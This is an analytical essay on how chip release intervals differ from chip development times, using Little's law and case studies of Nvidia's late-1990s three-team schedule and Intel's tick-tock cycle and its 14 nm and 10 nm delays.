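# How often chips are released and how long one chip takes to develop

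## Release interval and development time

A computer chip takes years to develop. Engineers decide what a new processor should do, describe it in code, check the code for mistakes, turn it into a physical layout and send the layout to a factory. The factory's first chips usually need corrections. Chip companies still often release a new product every year. Apple, for instance, releases a new phone processor every year, although each one takes about four years to develop.

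A chip company starts a new design project, which the industry calls a "program", well before the earlier ones have finished. Similarly, a university with a four-year degree has four classes on campus at once, so it graduates a class every year.

The release interval, or cadence, is the time between one product generation reaching customers and the next. Development time, or latency, is the time one chip program takes from start to finish. Outsiders can calculate the release interval from launch dates, but companies mostly keep development times private, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. This matters in arguments about AI takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, because yearly chip releases can look like evidence that better AI would lead to better chips within a year.

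### The stages of a chip program

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, a guide to chip-design software from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divide a program into thirteen steps. Seven stages are enough to follow the timing:

1. Architecture: planners set targets for performance, power, size and cost, and architects divide the chip into blocks and decide how the blocks connect. Published durations are scarce. In a four-year program, the figures for the later stages leave roughly 12 to 18 months.
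2. Detailed design: engineers write out the chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, at a level of detail called register transfer level (RTL), and software converts that code into a layout of logic gates and wires. The chip company SiMa.ai took 18 months from RTL to the finished layout, according to Synopsys' *From Concept to Tape-Out*, a supplier's account of a successful customer and so perhaps on the quick side.
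3. Verification: engineers simulate the design, and prove some parts of it mathematically, to find errors before manufacture. This work runs alongside detailed design and takes about half of project time in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), or some nine months' worth of an 18-month stretch.
4. Tape-out: the company hands the finished design to the factory. This is a date on the calendar and adds almost no time of its own.
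5. Fabrication: the factory makes masks, which carry the pattern for each layer, and builds the chips up on silicon wafers. Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to first chips at 8 to 12 weeks, though their summary list has 3 to 4 months for fabrication. Customers can pay for priority and save several weeks.
6. Testing of first silicon: engineers power up the first chips, look for faults and work out how to fix them. The AI-chip company Rebellions had a live demonstration running five weeks after its chips arrived, according to Design & Reuse's *Using Synopsys Tools, Complex AI SoC Achieves Verification in 5 Weeks* (2025). That is a fast case, and a chip that needs a revised design takes months longer.
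7. Volume ramp: output rises from first shipments to full production. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, gives 12 to 18 months for everything between tape-out and volume production of an AI chip for cars. Take away fabrication and a first round of tests, and something like six months to a year remains for revisions and the build-up of production.

Wong and colleagues describe development stages that overlap heavily, with timing failures in the layout sending engineers back to redo earlier work. Software teams write drivers on machines that imitate the chip, months before the chip exists. Design can also begin before the manufacturing process is ready, because the largest customers get access to a new process node (a generation of manufacturing technology) three years or more before production. Early customers had a preliminary design kit for Intel's 18A node in September 2022.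 Intel released the final version to outside customers in July 2024 and launched its own first processors on the node in January 2026, 40 months after the preliminary kit and 18 months after the final one.

Project plans also probably understate development time. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reported that 75% of projects in the 2024 Siemens survey were behind schedule, compared with about two-thirds historically. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Harry Foster, chief verification scientist at Siemens, reports that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% two years before. Siemens sells verification software, and the answers are self-reported. The organisers also changed how they recruited participants in 2024, which makes comparisons with earlier decades less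 reliable, but the 5% and 14.4% figures both come from after that change. It seems nearly everyone should expect to have the chip manufactured at least once more, and Wong and colleagues say that each extra round adds months to the schedule, plus tens of millions of dollars for an advanced set of masks.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Most published "development times" cover only some of these stages. For example, several figures are in circulation for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running AI models. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June with its partner Broadcom, it wrote in the summary that the chip went "from design to production in nine months". Later in the announcement, it described the same nine months as running from initial design to tape-out, which happens well before production. OpenAI repeated the second version in August.

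Development time also depends on which start and end dates are used. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and tape-out to November 2025, and counts about 16 months from hiring the first team members. OpenAI's count of nine months to tape-out would put the start in February 2025, so it presumably leaves out the hiring and some early architecture work. OpenAI planned a first deployment by the end of 2026, about 30 months after the mid-2024 start. Shan and colleagues expect production to ramp gradually over 2027 with most of the output late in the year, about 40 months after that start.

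General estimates also cover different parts of development. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a typical timeline of about 18 months and concludes that a new chip does not require years of development. However, its timeline runs from the RTL phase until the first chips are up and running, so it excludes architecture and the volume ramp. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years for designing a custom chip from scratch. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designed a small processor, gives 18 to 36 months for bringing a new leading-edge design to market, with hundreds of engineers and well over $400 million. That estimate covers more of the program but is still shorter than Apple's four years.

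Even if these numbers all used the same endpoints, not all of them would be comparable. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, argues that a ratio between the development speeds of two eras is meaningless unless the product, its complexity, the staffing, the technology and the standard for accepting the result are all similar enough. The same applies to comparing two companies in the same year, for example when one has a thirty-person team developing a small inference chip and the other is developing a flagship graphics processor.

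From here on, development time means the time from the start of architecture work to the first volume shipments, including fabrication, testing and any revisions. Engineering samples in a laboratory don't count as shipments. By this definition, Jalapeño's development time is at least two and a half years, regardless of the nine-month figure.

### Several programs at once

Pipelining means running several chip programs at once with staggered starts, so that releases come more often than any one program could deliver them. The number of programs a company needs follows from a theorem about queues that John Little published in 1961. In its usual form, which Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, proves in a few lines, it is

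L = λW

where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time an item spends inside. If 100 customers an hour enter a supermarket and each stays for half an hour, there are on average 50 customers in the shop.

For a chip company the items are programs. A program enters the system when architecture work starts and leaves it at the first volume shipments, so W is the development time. On a steady schedule with no cancellations, the company starts programs as often as it releases chips, and λ is one divided by the release interval. That gives

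programs in progress = development time ÷ release interval

A 48-month program with a release every 12 months means four programs at once. With a release every 24 months it means two.

The proof counts the same program-months in two ways. A company that releases a chip every 12 months and spends 48 months on each starts ten programs in ten years. At 48 months each, they take 480 program-months of work (the programs that straddle the beginning and end of the decade balance out). Spread over 120 months, that is an average of four programs in progress at a time. Little explains that an item in a queue is also an item waiting, so each month a program is under way adds one to that month's count of active programs and one month to the program's age. These are averages, so the starts don't have to be evenly spaced. Cancelled programs complicate the calculation because they occupy engineers without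 producing a release, and a company that cancels some of its chips must start more than it releases.

Any two of the release interval, the development time and the number of active programs give the third, as Little points out, but an outsider usually knows only the release interval. A new chip every 12 months could come from one 12-month program, four overlapping 48-month programs or six overlapping 72-month programs, all with the same launch dates. The number of active programs is also hard to observe. *Six Myths of Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2012) says that unfinished work in product development generally is mostly information, so there are no physical signs when the amount of it doubles, and that accounting rules generally give it zero value.

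Starting more programs can slow all of them down. The same article applies Little's law to development projects and warns against starting more of them than the staff can vigorously pursue. It reports surveys in which the average product-development manager planned to use more than 98% of capacity, and it argues that when work is this unpredictable, adding 5% more can make it take 100% longer. Suppose a company has enough engineers for two 48-month programs and starts four. If each program now takes 96 months because the engineers are split among all four, the release interval is 96 ÷ 4, or 24 months, the same as before. The company would release twice as often only if each of the four programs still took 48 months.

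Four programs need not require four complete teams. Architects have finished most of their work by the time verification is busiest, so they can move on to the next chip. Wong and colleagues describe companies setting strict completion deadlines so that engineers are free in time for the next project. When programs share engineers this way, a late one can delay the next.

### How long a new idea waits

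An idea for a major new feature, such as a different kind of arithmetic unit, has to get into a chip program before that program's feature freeze, the point after which the company can't add a major feature without delaying the chip. (The RTL freeze, when engineers lock the finished code and allow only reviewed fixes, comes later.) An idea that misses the feature freeze has to go into the next program, so it takes longer to reach customers.

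If freezes come at regular intervals and ideas turn up at random, the average wait for a freeze is half the release interval. After that the idea has to sit through the rest of the program:

average time to market = (release interval ÷ 2) + time from freeze to shipment

The following numbers are assumed for easy arithmetic and don't describe any particular company. Each program takes 48 months and freezes its features at month 12, which leaves 36 months from freeze to shipment.

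| Release interval | Programs in progress | Average wait for a freeze | Freeze to shipment | Average time to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 2 | 12 months | 36 months | 48 months |
| 12 months | 4 | 6 months | 36 months | 42 months |
| 6 months | 8 | 3 months | 36 months | 39 months |

Shortening the release interval from 24 months to 12 doubles the number of releases, and the number of programs the company has to pay for, but cuts the average time to market by only an eighth, from 48 months to 42. An idea that just misses a freeze gains more than the average, since its time to market falls from 60 months to 48. An idea that arrives the day before a freeze takes 36 months on either schedule, and no release schedule can bring the average below that.

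Changes within a development program can reduce the average more than releasing chips more often. If the company could keep its feature list open until month 24, the average on the 12-month schedule would fall from 42 months to 30, twice the saving from doubling the releases. Cutting six months from the work between freeze and shipment would lower the average on the 24-month schedule to 42 months without adding programs.

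Real schedules are less regular than this, and irregularity makes the average wait longer. If the gaps between freezes alternate between 6 and 18 months, there is still one freeze a year on average, but the average wait rises from 6 months to 7.5 because more ideas arrive during the long gaps. The formula also holds only if the idea is ready to use when it arrives and the next program has room for it.

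### New architectures and derivatives

The interval between releases is often too short for a full development program, because many releases are derivatives. A company makes a derivative by modifying an existing design instead of starting a new architecture, but sells both as new chips.

Intel's schedule from the mid-2000s separated minor updates from new designs unusually clearly. WikiChip describes a "tick" as moving the existing microarchitecture (the internal organisation of the processor) to a new manufacturing process with only light changes. A "tock" used that process for a new microarchitecture, which normally introduced the big features. SemiAccurate lists Nehalem, Sandy Bridge and Haswell among the new architectures, with minor updates such as Westmere and Ivy Bridge in the years between. Customers got updated chips every year and a new architecture every other year.

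An idea that needs a new architecture can enter development only when a new architecture is being designed. Under the table's assumptions, if a company launches a chip every 12 months but alternates new architectures with derivatives, the freezes that matter for such an idea are 24 months apart, and its average time to market goes back to 48 months.

Derivatives also distort the average development time. If the company's new architectures take 48 months, its derivatives take 24, and it ships one of each every two years, the average across all its chips is 36 months, which matches neither kind. Little's law holds separately for each kind, so the company has two new architectures and one derivative in development at any time.

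The line between a new design and a derivative is blurry. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20 to 30% of the RTL in most modern chips that combine many functions is custom work done in-house, with the rest reused or licensed. Tom's Hardware attributes some of Broadcom's speed to reusing its own logic across different customers' chips. A workable test is whether the program began with new architecture work, even if the finished chip contains many old blocks.

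Derivatives can still be worthwhile. According to TechPowerUp, Jim Keller, a processor designer who worked on AMD's Zen, considers refining an existing design the most efficient and least risky way to proceed until the returns diminish. He favours a new architecture every three to five years, and thought Intel tended to keep one design for closer to ten. Some improvements arrive before the next derivative. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version of Jalapeño, already in the factory nine months after the original tape-out, does roughly 25% more work per watt than the first silicon.

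## Nvidia's three teams and six-month releases in the late 1990s

In the late 1990s Nvidia, then a small company designing graphics chips for PCs, shortened both its development time and its release interval within about three years. The development time fell first, because the company was running out of money and had to rush out a chip called the RIVA 128. The release interval fell when Nvidia began running three development teams at once. Later accounts often confuse these two changes.

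### The RIVA 128

Nvidia's first chip, the NV1, took about two years to develop and flopped in 1995. It built 3D images from curved four-sided patches, while Direct3D, the Microsoft software interface that game developers soon adopted, used triangles. Nvidia then abandoned its second chip, which used the same method as the first. *NVIDIA emulation journey, part 1* (starfrost013, 2025), by a hobbyist who is writing software to imitate the RIVA 128, puts the company's bank balance in late 1996 at $3 million and its spending at $330,000 a month. That left Nvidia about nine months, but a complete redesign would have taken two years.

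Nvidia designed the RIVA 128 in about nine months, according to starfrost013. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, remembers it as "about six to seven, eight months" in *Nvidia*, a podcast episode from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's first investors. Huang says chip companies at the time normally taped out a design, wrote software for the chips that came back, found bugs, changed the design and taped it out again. Getting from the first tape-out to production often took a year to a year and a half.

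Nvidia could afford only one tape-out, so its engineers had to find the bugs before the chip was made. They bought an emulator, a machine the size of a refrigerator that plugs into a PC and behaves like the unfinished chip. (It was leftover stock from a manufacturer that, according to Huang, had gone out of business.) The emulated chip ran extremely slowly. Windows took 15 minutes to start, and the first bug was a misdrawn letter C. But engineers could fix a bug in the emulated chip by changing the design code, whereas fixing one in a finished chip meant having the factory make a new version. They could also write the drivers, the software that lets a PC use the chip, before the chip arrived.

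Nvidia continued to test chip designs in emulation before sending them to the factory. Computer Graphics World's *Inside Nvidia's Emulation Lab* describes engineers checking whether an emulated chip can draw a triangle, then a red triangle, and working up to the hardest graphics tasks.

Nvidia also saved time by reusing existing designs. Although the RIVA 128 switched to triangles, starfrost013 traces much of its complicated internal structure back to the NV1, and Nvidia licensed the circuits for older PC graphics modes from Weitek, another company. The nine-month figure is therefore for a chip that reused a good deal of existing work, while the two-year estimate is for a design from scratch.

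The nine-month figure also leaves out the end of the program. According to Nvidia's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (1998), the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company introduced the RIVA 128 in April 1997 and began shipping it in volume that August. If the nine months ended with the April introduction, work started around July 1996. If they ended in January 1997, when starfrost013 thinks Nvidia finished the first version of the design, work started around April 1996. The time from the start of design to volume shipments was therefore 13 to 16 months. The IEEE Computer Society gives 18 months, but counts from Microsoft's release of DirectX, the software package that includes Direct3D. Nvidia had taken 25 months from its founding in April 1993 to introduce the NV1, so it cut its development time by more than a third and perhaps by nearly half.

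Nvidia took a large risk in doing so, because a serious fault in the first chips would probably have bankrupted the company. The rush also hurt image quality. The RIVA 128 was very fast, but it lacked some of Direct3D's methods for blending colours, took a shortcut with textures that left visible seams, and came with rough drivers. Huang recalls that the chip worked the first time, and it does seem to have worked well enough to sell. Nvidia took in $5.2 million from product sales in the quarter to September 1997, before it had a revised version ready in October with some errors fixed and the unused audio circuits removed. Emulation also couldn't prevent manufacturing problems. In December 1997 a low yield (the share of chips that work) at Nvidia's only manufacturer held back sales.

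### Three teams, two seasons

PC makers typically released new models up to twice a year, in spring and fall, and chose the graphics chips for them in advance. In late December, Glaskowsky (1997) wrote in *3D Vendors Prepare for Rough Seas in ’98* that chip companies had until spring to finish their products for the next Christmas. A chip that missed its season could lose half a year of sales.

Nvidia set up three separate development teams, each with 18 months to take a chip from start to market, according to *Strategy at Nvidia* (2012), a blog's version of a chapter from Richard Rumelt's book *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy*. If the teams start at months 0, 6 and 12, they deliver at months 18, 24 and 30. The first team starts its next chip at month 18 and delivers it at month 36. A new product therefore comes out every six months, although each takes 18 months to develop. By Little's law, three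 programs are in progress at a time (18 ÷ 6).

Tae Kim's history of the company, *The Nvidia Way*, calls the same scheme "Three Teams, Two Seasons". Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of The Nvidia Way* describes it as three simultaneous design efforts, timed to PC makers' two yearly updates. Another post from the Rumelt series, *Strategy at Nvidia; Guiding Policy* (2012), adds a technical reason. Huang thought graphics performance could improve three times as fast as ordinary processor performance, which would let Nvidia offer a substantial upgrade every six months while the rest of the industry needed 18.

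With a schedule this tight, one late chip would have left Nvidia without a new product for a season. Nvidia reduced this risk by using more emulators, which let its programmers start on drivers four to six months before the first real chips arrived, and by having software that could stand in for missing hardware. Curtis Priem, another co-founder, had designed a "resource manager", a small operating system for the graphics chip. Rosenthal (2025), who worked on the design with Priem, explains in *The Dawn Of Nvidia's Technology* that programs could only send requests to virtual objects and had no way to detect whether circuits or software carried them out. If a feature was broken or unfinished, even long after the feature freeze, Nvidia could move it into software and ship the chip on time, though the feature would run more slowly. At most rivals, Kim writes, the same problem would have delayed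 the chip.

The two books seem to differ on when the plan began. In Rumelt's account, Nvidia was already following it when the company spent its last cash on emulators and a new chip, while Kim seems to place it after the RIVA 128. The company's finances fit the later date better. Nvidia spent $616,000 on research and development in the first quarter of 1997 and $3.8 million in the first quarter of 1998, and it attributed the increase mainly to additional staff and related costs. The 1997 budget seems too small to have paid for three full teams.

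### The releases from RIVA 128 to GeForce2

| Chip | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| RIVA 128 | Introduced April 1997, volume shipments August 1997 | New architecture, with parts inherited from the NV1 |
| RIVA 128ZX | Announced February 1998, first shipments March 1998 | Derivative |
| RIVA TNT | Announced March 1998, released fall 1998 | New architecture |
| RIVA TNT2 | May 1999 | Derivative |
| GeForce 256 | August 1999 | New architecture |
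| GeForce2 GTS | April 2000 | Derivative |
| GeForce2 Ultra | August 2000 | Derivative |

The TNT2 and GeForce 256 dates are from Nvidia's own timeline. Shimpi (2001), in *Looking Back at 2000 Part 2*, gives the TNT and GeForce2 GTS dates and explains that Nvidia aimed to release new technology every fall and "refresh" it the following spring, usually with a smaller manufacturing process, higher clock speeds and whatever features it could add without changing the core much. The 128ZX fits that pattern because it added support for more memory and a faster connection to the processor. The GeForce 256 was a larger change. MicroDesign Resources (2000) lists it as one of the first two mainstream graphics chips to take over geometry processing (working out where each triangle belongs on the screen) from the PC's main processor.

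Nvidia averaged about one release every six months from the 128ZX's first shipments to the GeForce2 GTS, with gaps of three to eight months. It introduced new architectures, and the ideas that required them, only about once a year. The TNT came nearly a year and a half after the RIVA 128's introduction, and the GeForce 256 came a little under a year after the TNT.

These dates don't exactly fit three equal 18-month programs. If the TNT2 took 18 months, Nvidia started it around November 1997, well before the TNT was on sale. That is possible, but the TNT2 was a refresh and probably took less time. An 18-month program for the TNT would have started in the spring of 1997, when Nvidia was spending very little on development, so either only a few people worked on it at first or it took less than 18 months. The 18-month figure is probably what Nvidia planned for each chip.

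Nvidia released the GeForce2 Ultra on schedule in the fall of 2000, but buyers had expected a new architecture, the NV20. According to AnandTech's *The value of a dollar*, the Ultra instead used GeForce2 GTS chips hand-picked because they could run faster.

### 3dfx

Nvidia most needed to beat 3dfx, whose Voodoo Graphics chip had set the standard for PC games since October 1996. It soon overtook 3dfx in sales. Nvidia sold 6.4 million 3D chips in 1998 and 3dfx sold 5.2 million, though ATI sold 24.5 million, according to Microprocessor Report (1999).

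According to Rumelt's chapter, Nvidia's six-month releases would give it the better product about 83% of the time against a competitor on an 18-month cycle. This assumes that every chip is the best anyone can make on the day it comes out. The competitor then leads from its own release until Nvidia's next one, which is three months away on average. Three months is a sixth of 18, so Nvidia leads for the remaining five-sixths, or 83%. Development time doesn't affect the result as long as it is the same for both companies. The calculation favors Nvidia because it treats a spring refresh as a full step forward.

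By 2000, 3dfx had a slower release schedule than Nvidia and had fallen behind even that schedule. According to Shimpi, the Voodoo3 was almost a year old at the end of March 2000 and had no successor on sale. 3dfx had announced the Voodoo4 and Voodoo5 at a trade show in late 1999, but the first of them, the Voodoo5 5500, only became available in June 2000. By then Nvidia had launched the GeForce 256 and the GeForce2 GTS, and the GTS was noticeably faster than the 5500. Shimpi writes that Nvidia could have released the GTS much earlier but waited because its previous chip was still selling well and had no real competition. Nvidia bought 3dfx's core graphics assets in December 2000.

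Rumelt thinks Nvidia's release schedule caused 3dfx to make its mistakes. In the blog's version, *Strategy at Nvidia; The Competition* (2012), 3dfx spread its resources too thin by going after the mass market, then tried to compensate with a high-performance chip that its development process couldn't handle. Some of this fits the record. 3dfx promoted the new cards largely on their ability to smooth jagged edges, but Shimpi reports that turning this feature on cut their peak drawing speed by 50 to 75%.

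The claim that Nvidia induced 3dfx's overreach is weaker. In the same account, Rumelt also blames bad advice from Wall Street and the marketing instincts of a new chief executive, either of which could have led 3dfx to overreach without pressure from Nvidia. ATI faced the same release schedule and didn't collapse. It presented its Radeon chip in the week the GTS came out and delivered it three months later, sooner than Shimpi had expected, though ATI was also a much larger company. Showing that Nvidia induced the overreach would require evidence from inside 3dfx that managers chose the ambitious design because of Nvidia's schedule, and Rumelt offers none, at least in this version of his account. It seems safer to say that Nvidia's frequent releases made being late much more damaging for 3dfx.

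### "From 18 months to six"

Retellings of this story often confuse the time between releases with the time it takes to develop a chip. In Summarist's *Putting It Together*, a summary of Rumelt's book, a passage headed "Accelerated Development Cycles" describes Nvidia shortening the industry's 18-month cycle to six months. The next sentence mentions overlapping teams, which Nvidia would hardly have needed if each chip took only six months to develop.

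Kim's own wording could lead to the same mistake, because "product cycle" can mean either the time between releases or the time it takes to develop one chip. In an interview with Walt Hickey, he spoke of Nvidia speeding up its "product cycle" from 18 months to six, and he described the company's recent move to yearly AI chips in similar terms. A post on a Harvard site correctly reports that Nvidia used multiple development teams to release a chip every six months, against an industry average of 18.

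Six months would also have been implausibly short for developing a chip. The RIVA 128 took at least a year to reach volume shipments, even though the whole company depended on it, much of the old design was reused, and there was no second tape-out.

Staggering teams gets a new feature released sooner, but a shorter program would get it released much sooner still. Suppose a company has one team, an 18-month program and a feature freeze at month 6. A new idea waits an average of nine months for the next freeze and another 12 for the chip, or 21 months in all. With three staggered teams, the average wait for a freeze drops to three months and the total to 15, provided every release is open to new features. If one team could instead complete the program in six months, with the freeze at month 2, the total would be seven months.

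## Intel's tick-tock and its breakdown

Intel, the largest maker of PC processors, also began running staggered programs in the mid-2000s. Unlike Nvidia, which paid other companies to make its chips, Intel ran its own factories and moved them to a new process node about every two years. Its release schedule, called tick-tock, therefore had to suit both the designers and the factories. Intel kept to it for about eight years. Then the factories fell behind and new technology arrived late, but Intel still released new products about once a year.

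### How the scheme worked

Intel promised either a tick (an existing design on a new node) or a tock (a new microarchitecture) every year. The sequence went like this:

1. In the first year, Intel made a proven design with smaller transistors. The factory was still learning the new process, so it helped to have a chip with few surprises of its own.
2. In the second year, Intel put a new microarchitecture on the same node. By then the factory had a year of practice, so if the first chips misbehaved, the design was the likely cause.
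3. In the third year, Intel moved that microarchitecture to the next node, and the cycle began again.

A slide from Singhal (2008), in *Inside Intel Next Generation Nehalem Microarchitecture*, gives each node two years: 65 nm in 2005–06, 45 nm in 2007–08 and 32 nm in 2009–10. (These are names for successive nodes, with smaller numbers for smaller transistors.)

Park (2008) gives the most detailed account of the scheme in *Global Product Development in Semiconductor industry*, an MIT thesis based partly on interviews with Intel's architects and managers. Intel planned a new product every year, a major update every two years and a new platform (the processor plus its supporting chips and circuit board) every four. Computer makers could plan their own models around this schedule. Alternating ticks and tocks also kept Intel from combining its two biggest technical risks, a new manufacturing process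 and a new design, in the same program.

Park traces the scheme to a few bad years in the early 2000s, when Intel pursued high clock speeds and lost server customers to AMD's Opteron processor. Intel had also split single projects among teams around the world. On one important chip, three American sites developed different parts, an Israeli team handled design tools and verification, and an Indian team put everything together. The teams struggled to make the parts work together across so many time zones. Intel responded by giving each project to one site, or to two in the same time zone. It also decided to use one design for the core (the part of the chip that carries out instructions) in laptops, desktops and many servers.

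Brian Krzanich, who later became chief executive, gave investors a different explanation. In Intel's *Q2 FY2015 Earnings Call Transcript* (2015), he said that Intel adopted tick-tock because moves between nodes were taking longer, and that it added a second product to each node to compensate. Park's account explains the timing better, because the only earlier slowdown Krzanich mentioned, from one year to two, dates from 1975. Krzanich was also about to announce a third product on the current node, so a precedent was useful to him.

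### Merom and Penryn

The first tock was Merom, which went on sale in July 2006 as the Core 2. Intel gave the program to its design centre in Haifa, Israel, which had developed the low-power laptop chip Merom was based on. According to Park, the centre chose the features, tools and methods itself, which spared it long discussions with the rest of the company. As a kind of rehearsal, Intel released Yonah, a less ambitious dual-core chip made on the same 65 nm process, six months before Merom.

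The Haifa team gave Merom 64-bit computing, which AMD already had, but to finish on time it postponed multithreading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once, and faster connections to memory. The next chip, Penryn, was a tick and was supposed to bring only better performance and lower power use while Intel learned to use the 45 nm process. The postponed features therefore had to wait for the next tock, Nehalem, which arrived in November 2008, 28 months after Merom.

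Haifa was still working on Merom when Penryn needed more engineers, so Intel gave Penryn to two Californian design centres, Santa Clara and Folsom. The two centres sent key engineers to Haifa for several quarters to help finish Merom and learn its design and tools. *Intel CTO Rattner Talks* (Ferguson, 2007) gives Penryn's launch date as November 12, 2007, 16 months after Merom's. If Intel had waited for Merom to ship before starting Penryn, it would have had only those 16 months to complete the whole program.

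This overlap caused staffing problems. In Park's outline of a typical program, the early stages need only a small fraction of the peak number of engineers, so a site responsible for one whole program has too many people at the start and often too few at the end. Borrowing engineers helped only partly. One manager told Park that loaned workers cared most about their home site's project. Another said that two sites shared the recent tick mainly because no single site had enough people free.

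Intel's own schedules were also unreliable. Park found that Intel's sites competed to lead the next product, which encouraged them to promise a short program with a small team. They would then ask for many more people near the end. This is another reason to prefer a program's actual duration to its planned one.

### How long each program took

Park estimates that architecture and floorplanning (deciding where each block goes on the chip) take about half of the typical development time. Teams are most closely linked during these stages and when the finished blocks are combined. In between, each team can work on its block fairly independently, as long as the overall plan stays the same. A major new feature would change the plan for several teams, which helps explain why the feature freeze comes so long before a chip ships.

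Intel's engineers give the best figures for development time in years. Nehalem took about five years and thousands of engineers, according to Connected Social Media's *Intel’s Core i7* (2008), a page accompanying an Intel video. The next tock, Sandy Bridge, took four years, with more than 1,000 engineers at its peak, according to Globes' *Intel's Sandy Bridge revolution engineered in Haifa*. Shlomit Weiss, who oversaw Sandy Bridge, later led the Skylake team, which had worked on that chip for over four years, she said in Israel21c's *Intel Skylake made in Haifa*.

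Even these figures depend on what counts as the start of development. The Technion, the university in Haifa where many of the engineers studied, dates the start of Sandy Bridge's development to 2005, which would mean it took five to six years. In 2005 the Haifa team still had to finish Merom, so perhaps a few architects began Sandy Bridge then and most of the team joined them after Merom shipped.

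The launch dates offer a rough check.

| Chip | Kind | Node | First on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merom | Tock | 65 nm | July 2006 |
| Penryn | Tick | 45 nm | November 2007 |
| Nehalem | Tock | 45 nm | November 2008 |
| Westmere | Tick | 32 nm | January 2010 |
| Sandy Bridge | Tock | 32 nm | January 2011 |
| Ivy Bridge | Tick | 22 nm | April 2012 |
| Haswell | Tock | 22 nm | June 2013 |
| Broadwell | Tick | 14 nm | Late 2014 |
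| Skylake | Tock | 14 nm | August 2015 |

Intel's Haifa team developed Merom, Sandy Bridge and most of Skylake. Sandy Bridge came out 54 months after Merom, and Skylake 55 months after Sandy Bridge. Other teams developed Nehalem and Haswell, which were also released 55 months apart. *Israel Inside*, a history of Intel's research in Israel, describes Haswell as largely an American design. Haifa delivered a new architecture about every four and a half years, and so did the other teams together. Because their releases alternated, Intel had a new architecture every 27 months on average.

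The four and a half years between a site's launches falls within the four to five years of development that the engineers reported. The launch gap and the development time may differ, because a site can begin its next architecture before the last one ships, and Haifa also designed a tick, Ivy Bridge, between its two new architectures. If development took 54 months and Intel launched a new architecture every 27 months, then by Little's law it had about two in development at any time, plus the ticks.

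With the ticks included, Intel averaged a release every 13.6 months between Merom and Skylake. There is no sign that tick-tock shortened any chip's development. If Nehalem took five years, its development began in late 2003, before Intel had released any chip under tick-tock.

### The delays at 14 nm and 10 nm

The first serious delay came with Broadwell, the tick that moved Intel to 14 nm. Manufacturing problems made it several months late, according to *Intel Moves Away From Tick-Tock Chip Production Cycle* (Burt, 2016). Intel filled the gap in 2014 with slightly faster versions of Haswell.

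In July 2015 Krzanich told investors that Intel's last two moves to a new node had taken closer to two and a half years than two, and that he expected the same for the move to 10 nm. Intel would therefore add a third 14 nm product, Kaby Lake, in the second half of 2016. An analyst on the call described the new plan as "tick-tock-tock". Cannonlake, Intel's first 10 nm chip, would slip from late 2016 to the second half of 2017. Krzanich said customers cared about predictable dates as much as about the newest technology.

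Krzanich blamed the delays mainly on lithography, the step in which a factory prints a chip's pattern onto the wafer with light. The features had become too small to print in one exposure, so Intel had to split some layers into several patterns and print them one after another in precise alignment, a method called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors. Extreme ultraviolet lithography, a newer kind that uses a much shorter wavelength, would have reduced the number of exposures, but Intel didn't expect it to be ready for 10 nm.

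Intel made the slower schedule official in its annual report for 2015 (*Form 10-K*). It expected to use its 14 nm and 10 nm processes for longer while still "meeting the yearly market cadence for product introductions". *Intel's 'Tick-Tock' Seemingly Dead, Becomes 'Process-Architecture-Optimization'* (Cutress, 2016) describes the new three-step cycle. At 14 nm, Broadwell was the process step, Skylake was the architecture step, and Kaby Lake, a further derivative, was the optimization step.

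The change barely affected how often Intel planned to release a chip, but it lengthened the planned gap between new architectures from two years to three. Assuming, as before, a 48-month program with a feature freeze at month 12, an idea that needs a new architecture would take an average of 54 months to reach customers (18 waiting for the next freeze and 36 from freeze to shipment), up from 48.

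Intel fell behind the slower plan too. By early 2018 it expected to reach volume production at 10 nm in the second half of that year, but in April it postponed this again, to 2019 (Intel, 2018). It was already shipping a few 10 nm chips, but the yield was improving too slowly. AnandTech's *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* reports that some features needed four, five or six exposures. Krzanich said Intel understood the problems and had worked out improvements, but that these would take time to put into production.

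A year later, Intel was preparing a different chip, Ice Lake, as its first volume product at 10 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Qualifying 10nm Ice Lake CPUs, Expects First Full-Year Revenue Decrease* (2019). Ice Lake laptops went on sale in the second half of 2019, nearly three years later than Intel had originally planned to introduce the node.

### Yearly releases on an old design

Little of this was visible from the launch dates of desktop chips. All the chips in this table used versions of the 14 nm process.

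| Desktop generation | On sale | Core design | Most cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake | August 2015 | Skylake | 4 |
| Kaby Lake | January 2017 | Skylake | 4 |
| Coffee Lake | October 2017 | Skylake | 6 |
| Coffee Lake Refresh | October 2018 | Skylake | 8 |
| Comet Lake | May 2020 | Skylake | 10 |
| Rocket Lake | March 2021 | Sunny Cove, adapted | 8 |

A new generation came out every 13.4 months on average, about the same as the 13.6-month average from Merom to Skylake. But Chips and Cheese's *Sunny Cove* notes that Intel's best desktop processors used the Skylake design until early 2021, about five and a half years after it first went on sale. Under tick-tock, Intel had introduced a new architecture about every 27 months.

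The releases in between were still useful to buyers. Intel raised the maximum number of cores from four to ten and kept refining the 14 nm process, so many programs ran considerably faster. Competition from AMD, which released its Zen processors in 2017, gave Intel a strong reason to add cores. But an engineer with a better core design could not get it into a desktop chip during those years.

### Why the later designs had to wait

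AnandTech's *Intel Made Something Really Funny* includes abridged answers from December 2018 in which Intel's engineering leaders explained what had gone wrong. Murthy Renduchintala, the chief engineering officer, said Intel could have had much better 14 nm products if its designs had not been "node-locked" to 10 nm. Raja Koduri, the chief architect, said that when designs are tied to a process in this way and something goes badly wrong with the process, "the whole pipeline clogs up".

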